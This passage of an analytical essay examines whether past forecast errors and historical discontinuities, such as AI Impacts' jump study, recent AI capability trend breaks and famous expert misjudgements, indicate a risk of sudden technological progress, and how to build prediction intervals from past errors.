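A typical error is therefore about 10K. With normally distributed shocks, about one forecast in 44 under-predicts progress by more than 20K, and just as many over-predict it by that much. If K is 0.10, an error of 20K is a factor of 7.4, even though the model contains no leaps.

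An under-prediction of 20K has, on average, the same 80 to 20 split. About 16K comes from a trend estimate that was 0.8K a year too slow because the five years before the forecast were unusually poor. The other 4K comes from later shocks, but the 20 years after the forecast were nearly ordinary, each only 0.2K better than the true trend.

### Looking at the changes themselves

A jump is a change within one period that far exceeds the earlier trend and its usual fluctuations, so finding one requires looking at the changes from period to period. In the following example, an invented index has gained 10 points a year, with fluctuations of about 2 points, and a forecaster extends that trend.

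| What happens | Gains in years 1 to 5 | Error after 5 years | Gains in years 6 to 10 | Error after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 35, 10, 10, 10, 10 | +25 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | +25 |
| A steeper slope | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | +25 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | +50 |
| Steady acceleration | 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 | +25 | 21, 23, 25, 27, 29 | +100 |

After five years the error is 25 points in every case, but the yearly gains differ. In the case of the jump, one year's gain is 12.5 standard deviations above the old trend, and then gains return to that trend. With the steeper slope, the gain is 2.5 standard deviations above the old trend every year. The jump therefore produces the smallest error after ten years, even though it is the most dramatic event in the table.

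Using yearly changes also has problems. Among 1,000 normally distributed changes, one or two will exceed the trend by more than three standard deviations by chance. And if someone had measured the index only once every five years, all three histories would show the same gain of 75 points, so we couldn't tell a sudden jump from a steady rise.

### Jumps in historical trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has done the most extensive search for jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in areas ranging from ship size to superconductors. It measures each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. For example, suppose a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now brings it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken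 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". Many of the historical series are sparse or erratic, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break from an established trend. Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had a large one. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a large jump that was also a clear break. Ten events, including the following five, caused these jumps.

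| Year | Event | Measure | Change | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Time to send a short message | From over a week to hours | 2,085 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner | 351 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive effect per weight, compared with TNT | From about 2 to 4,500 | About 7,000 |
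| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | From about 14 hours to 24 minutes | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature of superconduction | From about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

The 32% comes from trends that AI Impacts deliberately chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it is at best a rough upper limit for technologies in general. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. Large jumps were rare even in these trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts their average rate at 0.1% per trend per year, or about 2% over 20 years. On average, clear, large jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress.

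Measuring jumps in years also makes them easy to find in slow trends and nearly impossible to find in fast ones. Before the Egyptian pyramids, the tallest structure had grown from 5 to 13 metres in seven thousand years. At that rate, a building 11 centimetres taller than the record would have been a century ahead of the trend. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes half the time, was doubling about every seven months by METR's earlier estimate. A ten-year jump would multiply that time horizon by about 145,000, turning one hour into some 70 years of full-time work.

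Two of the 38 trends concern AI: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a ten-year jump, but this is weak evidence against jumps in AI because ten years is a high threshold. At one point in 2008, the chess rating was about four years ahead of its trend. On METR's scale, four years of progress at once would be an increase by a factor of more than 100.

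Some of the jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were far faster than ships. Grace argues that someone following trends in both speed and range could have predicted the similar jump in 1957, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. So some jumps are predictable, and forecasts can also be badly wrong without a jump occurring.

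Jumps also don't always matter much. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Grace found that jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of ships. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive effect per weight, but not clearly in effect per dollar. Penicillin was a famous breakthrough, but AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis when it arrived.

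The size of a jump can also depend on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But those warships had been growing faster than exponentially. Compared with a hyperbolic curve, which rises without limit as it nears a particular date, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may therefore warn of further fast progress, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The method may produce part of the pattern. If a trend speeds up from 1 unit a year to 20, the next yearly measurement shows 20 years of progress at the old rate, which counts as a 19-year jump even though only the slope has changed. AI Impacts generally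 starts a new trend only at the third point of a faster period, so a single change of slope can count as two jumps.

The study can't show whether upward jumps are more common than downward ones, because most of its trends are records, such as the tallest building or the fastest crossing, and a record can stall but can't fall. Nobody built anything taller than the pyramids for almost four thousand years, so extending their builders' trend would have over-predicted progress enormously.

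### Trend breaks in AI

Recent measures of AI capability show changes of slope more clearly than jumps. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Someone who extended the old slope would have been about 14 points too low after two years, even without a jump. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

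An index is more suitable for this purpose than a single benchmark, because steady gains in ability can make a test score shoot up. In the statistical model Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses for its mathematics index, a system with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a determines how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones. Suppose that every problem in a benchmark has the same difficulty and that a is 0.4. A system 5 points below that difficulty scores 12%, and one 5 points above it scores 88%. At 15 points a year, the best score would climb from 12% to 88% in eight months, while ability rose at its usual pace.

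Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by fitting each curve to early results and testing how well it predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics measure). The best fit for these three used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher, which suggests a one-off jump, and rose two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not establish that there was a jump.

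The fourth measure, an index for the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its tasks allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their training on such conditions. But the index includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are easier to train on because computers can check answers automatically.

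Another break is visible at Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating AI development. METR estimated that scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

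Whether this looks like a jump depends on which models the analyst includes. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. However, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

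Even if Mythos was a jump, it was small by historical standards. Anthropic placed the preview version 5.8 points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Some of that lead may come from size, since Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Anthropic's earlier ones.

METR and the blogger nostalgebraist also disagree about what caused the change of slope. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In an entry added in November 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, with roughly straight lines before and after. On this view, Anthropic may have benefited from the same training methods for reasoning models, but later than OpenAI. The steeper slope may then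 just continue, whereas if METR is right, better models could speed up research further, as in the accelerating history in the table of invented gains.

Adding up companies' revenues can show an acceleration that no single company experienced. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total's growth rate approaches Anthropic's. If a company with 10% of all revenue grows tenfold every year and the rest grows 3.5-fold, total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though both growth rates stay constant.

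Faster progress on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI, at 80% reliability, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is also getting harder to measure. This makes it easier to miss a future jump, or to think one has happened when it hasn't.

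### Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers

The intuition that experts fail to foresee sudden progress comes largely from a few famous stories. The philosopher Toby Ord tells three of them in *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses the same stories in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

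In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy, and the next morning Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but less than four years later he oversaw the first nuclear reactor. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Ord and Yudkowsky take these cases as reasons to distrust leading experts who confidently say that a technology is impossible or far away.

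The details are less clear-cut. Ord acknowledges in footnotes that Szilard's idea may not have come the very next day and that Rutherford may not have meant what he said. Rutherford's dismissal also helped provoke the discovery, so the timing was not a coincidence. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%, and things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The evidence for Wright's prediction is his own 1908 recollection of a private remark, which he may have made in a moment of discouragement.

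Defenders of the stories can answer several of these points. If Rutherford's words spurred Szilard on, the future was even harder to predict than it seemed, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that effect. Even if Fermi was well calibrated, anyone who heard him say "remote" without asking for a number would have badly underestimated the danger. A critic who looks hard enough can find an excuse for almost any failed forecast, so rejecting every imperfect case would hide real failures.

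These answers are reasonable, but they don't overcome the problem of selection. If experts had made 1,000 notable predictions about technology and only 1% were disastrously wrong, there would still be a 99% chance of at least four such failures among them. If half were disastrously wrong, at least four failures would be practically certain. Finding four therefore hardly helps us tell whether 1% or half of predictions are that bad. Four failures in a random sample of four would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is one in 100 million if 1% of predictions are that bad and one in 16 if half are.

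Hand-picked cases can still set a minimum for how often inventions come as a surprise, if the list they come from is short. If nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are both among the 100 most important inventions, and both surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of those inventions were surprises. This minimum is modest but useful, provided that nobody drew up the list with these two cases in mind.

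A technology can also arrive earlier than expected without a jump in capability. The Wrights' first aeroplane flew only a few hundred feet, and nobody flew nonstop across the Atlantic until 16 years later. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956. Nuclear weapons were both a jump and a surprise, but some of the surprise came from wartime secrecy. Harry Truman was not told about the bomb while he was vice president, although Soviet leaders knew of the American project. Unreleased AI models could cause a similar surprise on a smaller scale, since progress that a company saw month by month may reach everyone else all at once.

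A more informative test would take a list of jumps compiled for another purpose, such as the ten events AI Impacts identified, and check what experts expected shortly before each one. This would show how often jumps surprised experts, but not how often experts predicted jumps that never came.

### How little a few extremes reveal

Even with unbiased cases, rare events are hard to count. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with seeing none at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05. Since the natural log of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

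p = 3/n.

For example, 60 independent forecasts without a single extreme error still allow a true rate of about 5%, or one in 20.

Past cost records give very loose limits by this rule. Farmer and Lafond's dataset contains only 11 non-overlapping 20-year periods. Even if none of them contained a jump, the chance of one in the next 20 years could be as high as 24%. (The shortcut gives 27% because it is less accurate for small n.) Their 684 one-year hindcasts give a tighter limit, because short records can contribute too. If none of those years contained a jump and all were independent, the limit would be 0.44% a year, or about 8% over 20 years. The limit for AI is too loose to be useful, since five yearly changes without a jump are compatible with a 45% chance of a jump each year.

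A single extreme error gives only a rough estimate of how often such errors occur. If one in 100 independent forecasts has an extreme error, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, a factor of about 200.

The uncertainty is even greater for errors larger than any in the record. Suppose ten of 1,000 independent errors exceed 4 units, and above 4 units the share of errors larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). The best estimate of α from k extreme errors has a standard error of roughly α/√k. If the estimate from the ten errors is 4, the true value could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 6.5.

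| α | Chance of an error beyond 12 units |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.19%, or 1 in 520 |
| 4 | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,100 |
| 6.5 | 0.0008%, or 1 in 126,000 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 240, although they come from the same ten errors. If the three values of α are considered equally likely, the chance is 0.07%, more than five times the central estimate, because the heaviest tail contributes most of the average. So uncertainty about the tail is a reason to take extreme outcomes somewhat more seriously. But this reason comes from not knowing the tail's shape, and it applies just as much to extreme over-predictions.

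### What would support the inference

Forecast errors would be good evidence of a risk of sudden progress if the largest under-predictions contained jumps. To check this, an analyst could calculate what share of each extreme error arose in the year that contributed most to it. In the steady example with a 20-year error of 1.0, that share is 5%. If it were typically more than half, a slightly wrong trend could not explain the tail. The technologies would have to come from a list fixed before anyone knew the outcomes, and the measures would have to matter to users, as cost or overall performance does.

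Knowing why past jumps happened would also help. A threshold, such as the range needed to cross an ocean, is a reason to expect a jump and sometimes makes it possible to estimate when. A feedback loop, in which a technology speeds up its own development, is another reason, though it is more likely to increase the rate of progress than to cause a single jump. If a technology has neither, a jump in another field is only weak evidence that it will have one too.

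Sudden progress could still happen even if the record of forecast errors had equal tails. Suppose that in every decade a technology has a 5% chance of leaping ahead and a 5% chance of an equally large setback. The errors would be symmetric, but the risk of a leap would still be 5%. Rare leaps may also be missing from the record by chance. If each forecast has a 1% chance of being followed by a leap, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 independent forecasts will be.

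A jump can also come from a technology that was never part of the record. In the roughly thousand years before the atomic bomb, the power of explosives relative to their weight rose only from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. Even a complete study of how well people had forecast chemical explosives could not have shown how likely an atomic bomb was.

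## Does an asymmetry in past errors carry over to new forecasts?

Past errors help estimate how far a new forecast may miss, but are much less useful for predicting the direction. In a test on American energy projections, ranges centred on the new forecast usually did better than ranges that included the bias of earlier errors.

### Building a range from past errors

An analyst can turn a point forecast into a prediction interval without knowing how the forecaster produced it. She collects the forecaster's earlier errors at the same horizon, chooses two quantiles, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, and adds them to the new forecast. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, trace the method to a 1971 paper by Williams and Goodman and note that it works for expert judgement as well as for formulas. For a cost with log errors, this gives

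cost = forecast × exp(−error).

Suppose a forecaster expects a battery to cost $100 in ten years, and twenty of his earlier ten-year forecasts had these log errors:

−0.40, −0.30, −0.20, −0.15, −0.10, −0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 1.20.

Fourteen of the forecasts predicted too little progress, and the median error is +0.10. If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 21st among all the errors. The chance that it lies between the second-lowest and second-highest old errors is therefore 17/21, or 81%. There is likewise an 81% chance that its size, ignoring the sign, is at most the 17th smallest of the old sizes. The analyst can use these facts to build three different ranges.

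| Version | Range of errors | Range of costs | Old errors beyond the cheap end | Old errors beyond the dear end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric around the forecast | −0.50 to +0.50 | $61 to $165 | 3 | 0 |
| Shifted by the median error | −0.40 to +0.60 | $55 to $149 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate width for each side | −0.30 to +0.80 | $45 to $135 | 1 | 1 |

The shifted version moves the best estimate to $90 and measures the sizes of errors from there. Its true chance of containing the outcome is slightly below 81%, because the analyst estimated the shift from the same twenty errors. The version with separate widths fits the old errors best, but each of its limits depends on very few of them. Without the largest error, 1.20, its lower limit would rise from $45 to $55, while the symmetric version's would rise only from $61 to $67.

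It is also unclear whether this forecaster is biased. About 12% of the time, an unbiased forecaster would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, even if the twenty errors were independent.

The method is of little use for estimating extreme errors. A new error has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all twenty past errors, so an analyst can't set a limit that new errors have only a 1% chance of exceeding without assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution.

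### The case for copying the asymmetry

If the bias is constant, correcting for it works well. Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 observations and forecast them with deliberately flawed models. In one experiment, every forecast was off by a constant amount equal to the standard deviation of the random shocks. The 80% intervals from a standard formula that assumed no bias contained only 59% of outcomes one period ahead. Intervals built from past errors contained 78% or 79%, depending on whether they used the quantiles directly or fitted a normal curve to the errors. At ten periods ahead, the formula's intervals contained 69% of outcomes, and those built from past errors contained 74% or 75%.

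When the shocks had a long tail on one side, a normal curve fitted to past errors gave intervals that were too wide. In one such experiment, the normal curve's 80% intervals contained 87% of outcomes one period ahead, while the quantile-based intervals contained 78%.

Separate limits can also make intervals shorter. In *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines*, Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024) prove that a constant bias can lengthen a symmetric interval by up to twice the size of the bias, but does not change the length of an interval with separate limits. They tested this on organ measurements from reconstructed scans of 40 patients. Estimates of the right lung's volume had an average bias of 87 cubic centimetres. Symmetric 90% intervals were 304 cubic centimetres long, and intervals with separate limits were 200. For the heart, where the bias was less than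 2 cubic centimetres, symmetric intervals were 303 cubic centimetres long and intervals with separate limits were 450. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) also finds a theoretical advantage for separate limits when the model is biased.

All these results assume that new errors come from the same source as old ones. This is plausible for patients who go through the same scanner and software, but it is in doubt for forecasts of technology. Lee and Scholtes programmed the simulated bias in their experiment to be constant. They also recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten periods ahead, which means 120 years of yearly data. Even the milk record in Farmer and Lafond's data has only 79.

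### A test on energy projections

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested whether past errors in the *Annual Energy Outlook* helped predict later ones. They used editions from 1982 to 2016 and actual values from 1985 to 2015 for 18 quantities, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. They treated errors up to 2002 as the past errors and tested on the editions from 2003 to 2014. They left out the 2009 edition because the EIA had updated its main projection that year but not its alternative scenarios. They used log errors for prices and percentage errors for everything else.

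To compare whole distributions, they used the continuous ranked probability score. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and let H(x) be 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there upwards. The score is the total squared gap between the two,

score = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx.

Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute error. The table shows how it treats confidence.

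| Forecast | Score if the outcome is at the centre | Score if the outcome is 0.3 away |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0 | 0.30 |
| Normal curve, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Normal curve, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

A narrow forecast scores better than a wide one when it is right and worse when it is wrong. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe.

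Kaack and colleagues compared four ways of putting a distribution around the EIA's projection and ranked them by their average scores at horizons of two to nine years.

| Method | Centre | Spread | Quantities for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors as they were | Projection shifted by the median past error | Past errors | 2 |
| Centred past errors | Projection | Past errors minus their median | 4 |
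| Normal curve from errors | Projection | Standard deviation of past errors | 9 |
| Normal curve from history | Projection | Standard deviation of past changes in the quantity | 3 |

The normal curve based on past errors came first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities. For the twenty invented errors, this curve would have a standard deviation of 0.38 and an 80% range of ±0.49, almost the same as the symmetric version. Centring the past errors without changing their shape would give a range of −0.40 to +0.70 around the original forecast.

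The method that carried past bias over to new forecasts did worst. Kaack and colleagues also tested shifting the projection by the past bias alone, which made it less accurate for every quantity except coal production and residential energy use. Past errors were still useful for setting the width of the uncertainty range. Only 14% of outcomes fell between the EIA's own lowest and highest scenarios, although the agency doesn't assign these scenarios any probability. The normal curve based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for every quantity, whereas the uncentred errors, which keep the bias, did so for only six.

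The 18 quantities are not independent tests. Some are the same price before and after adjusting for inflation, and all the outcomes come from one period that included a deep recession and the shale gas boom. Each quantity had only five test outcomes at the nine-year horizon. Most of the quantities are also poor measures of technological progress.

The test is stronger evidence against carrying past bias into new forecasts than against giving the two sides of a forecast's range different widths. A normal curve extends beyond the largest past error and the distribution of collected errors does not, so some of the normal curve's advantage may come from its tails rather than its symmetry. Kaack and colleagues did not test a two-piece normal, which allows different widths without reproducing every chance feature of a small sample.

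Economic forecasts give a similar result. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, built 80% intervals for German growth, US growth and US inflation in three ways. The first used a normal curve, the second used the sizes of past errors but treated positive and negative errors as equally likely, and the third was a flexible method that let the two sides of the interval differ. They scored each interval by its width plus ten times how far the outcome fell outside it, so lower scores are better.

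| Forecasts | Normal curve | Random sign | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| German growth | 5.81 | 5.92 | 6.35 |
| American growth | 4.11 | 4.06 | 4.10 |
| American inflation | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.77 |

The flexible method was never clearly better, and for German growth it was worse. The normal curve could also shift to correct a bias, but forcing its centre to zero made very little difference. The German data contain 1,307 forecasts but cover only 32 years, so a real difference between the two sides would have been hard to learn.

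### Why an asymmetry may not last

The asymmetry in past errors may have arisen by chance. Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026) warn in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* that small samples can create an asymmetry that the underlying process lacks, and that upper and lower limits set separately may reproduce it. Their method penalizes unequal sides and uses the data to set the strength of the penalty, so the interval can be symmetric, asymmetric or something in between.

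Samples are smallest at the long horizons that matter most for technology. Kaack and colleagues had 31 forecast errors per quantity at the shortest horizons, 19 at twelve years and one at 21 years. Even the 19 come from heavily overlapping periods, since the years from 1985 to 2015 contain only two separate twelve-year periods.

Past errors can also mislead because conditions change. The EIA's coal price forecasts were too high for many years, then too low for many years. An analyst who corrected for the first bias would have lowered the later forecasts when they needed raising. Electricity sales grew faster than the EIA expected in the 1990s and later almost stopped growing. Kaack and colleagues tried giving more weight to the past errors that seemed most relevant to current conditions, but this improved the uncentred method only in some cases.

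Forecasters also change, and their track records reflect the change only after a delay. In 2026, the most recent ten-year forecasts that can be checked are from 2016. If forecasters have since noticed that they were too cautious and raised their forecasts, an analyst who raises those forecasts again corrects the same mistake twice.

If a forecaster's old bias was M and the new one is B in the same direction, correcting the new forecast by shifting it by M leaves a bias of size |B − M|. This is smaller than B only if B is more than half of M. In the battery example, M is 0.10, so if the remaining bias is 0.03, the shift turns it into a bias of 0.07 the other way. Shifting by half of M is safer because it helps whenever more than a quarter of the old bias remains.

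A forecaster may also overcorrect for past errors. Someone whose forecasts were too low by 0.10 and who now raises each one by 0.25 will be too high by 0.15. If an analyst then adds another 0.10 to correct for the old error, the forecasts will be too high by 0.25.

The few AI forecasters with a record over successive years show no common pattern of error that an analyst could use to correct the next forecast. Adjusting Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 by the size of the 2022 error would have made them much worse, while the Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on one benchmark. Cotra estimates that she expected too much progress on benchmarks in 2025 and too little in 2026. She may have overcorrected, but AI progress may also have sped up.

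Forecasters may also correct only part of a mistake, as the wind experts may have done in 2020 when they lowered their cost estimates but not their expected rate of decline. Nobody will know how much of the bias remains until later costs are known.

### When to shift and which side to widen

When there is no good reason to expect a particular kind of error, the safest choice is to leave the forecast unchanged and widen its range equally on both sides, using the spread of past errors at the same horizon. Results from Kaack and colleagues and from Krüger and Plett support this approach, which also guards against overly narrow ranges.

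Before shifting a new forecast to correct for past bias, an analyst needs evidence that the bias has lasted. The errors should lean the same way in several separate periods, not just in many forecasts about the same period. The analyst can also estimate the shift from the older half of the record and check whether it would have improved the forecasts in the newer half. Knowing the cause of the bias helps too. For example, a modeller who still assumes too high a minimum for solar costs will probably err in the same direction again. The International Energy Agency's solar projections were repeatedly too low, so shifting them upward would have helped, but solar power is an easy case to pick in hindsight. If the evidence for a lasting bias is suggestive but incomplete, shifting the forecast by half the estimated bias is a reasonable compromise.

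Widening only one side of a forecast's range makes sense when the past asymmetry has a cause that will also affect the new forecast. For example, the EIA's reference case excludes technological breakthroughs, so anyone who uses it as a forecast should allow more room for faster progress. Forecasts of arrival dates need more room on the late side. An asymmetry with no known cause is a weaker reason to widen one side, and it should at least remain after subtracting the median error and appear again in later data.

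Even then, the analyst should be slow to narrow the other side of the range. In the battery example, using separate widths lowers the low end from $61 to $45, but it also lowers the high end from $165 to $135, because few old forecasts happened to predict too much progress. Keeping the high end at $165 gives a range of $45 to $165. This is wider than either original range, but it doesn't depend on the next ten years bringing as few disappointments as the last twenty forecasts did.
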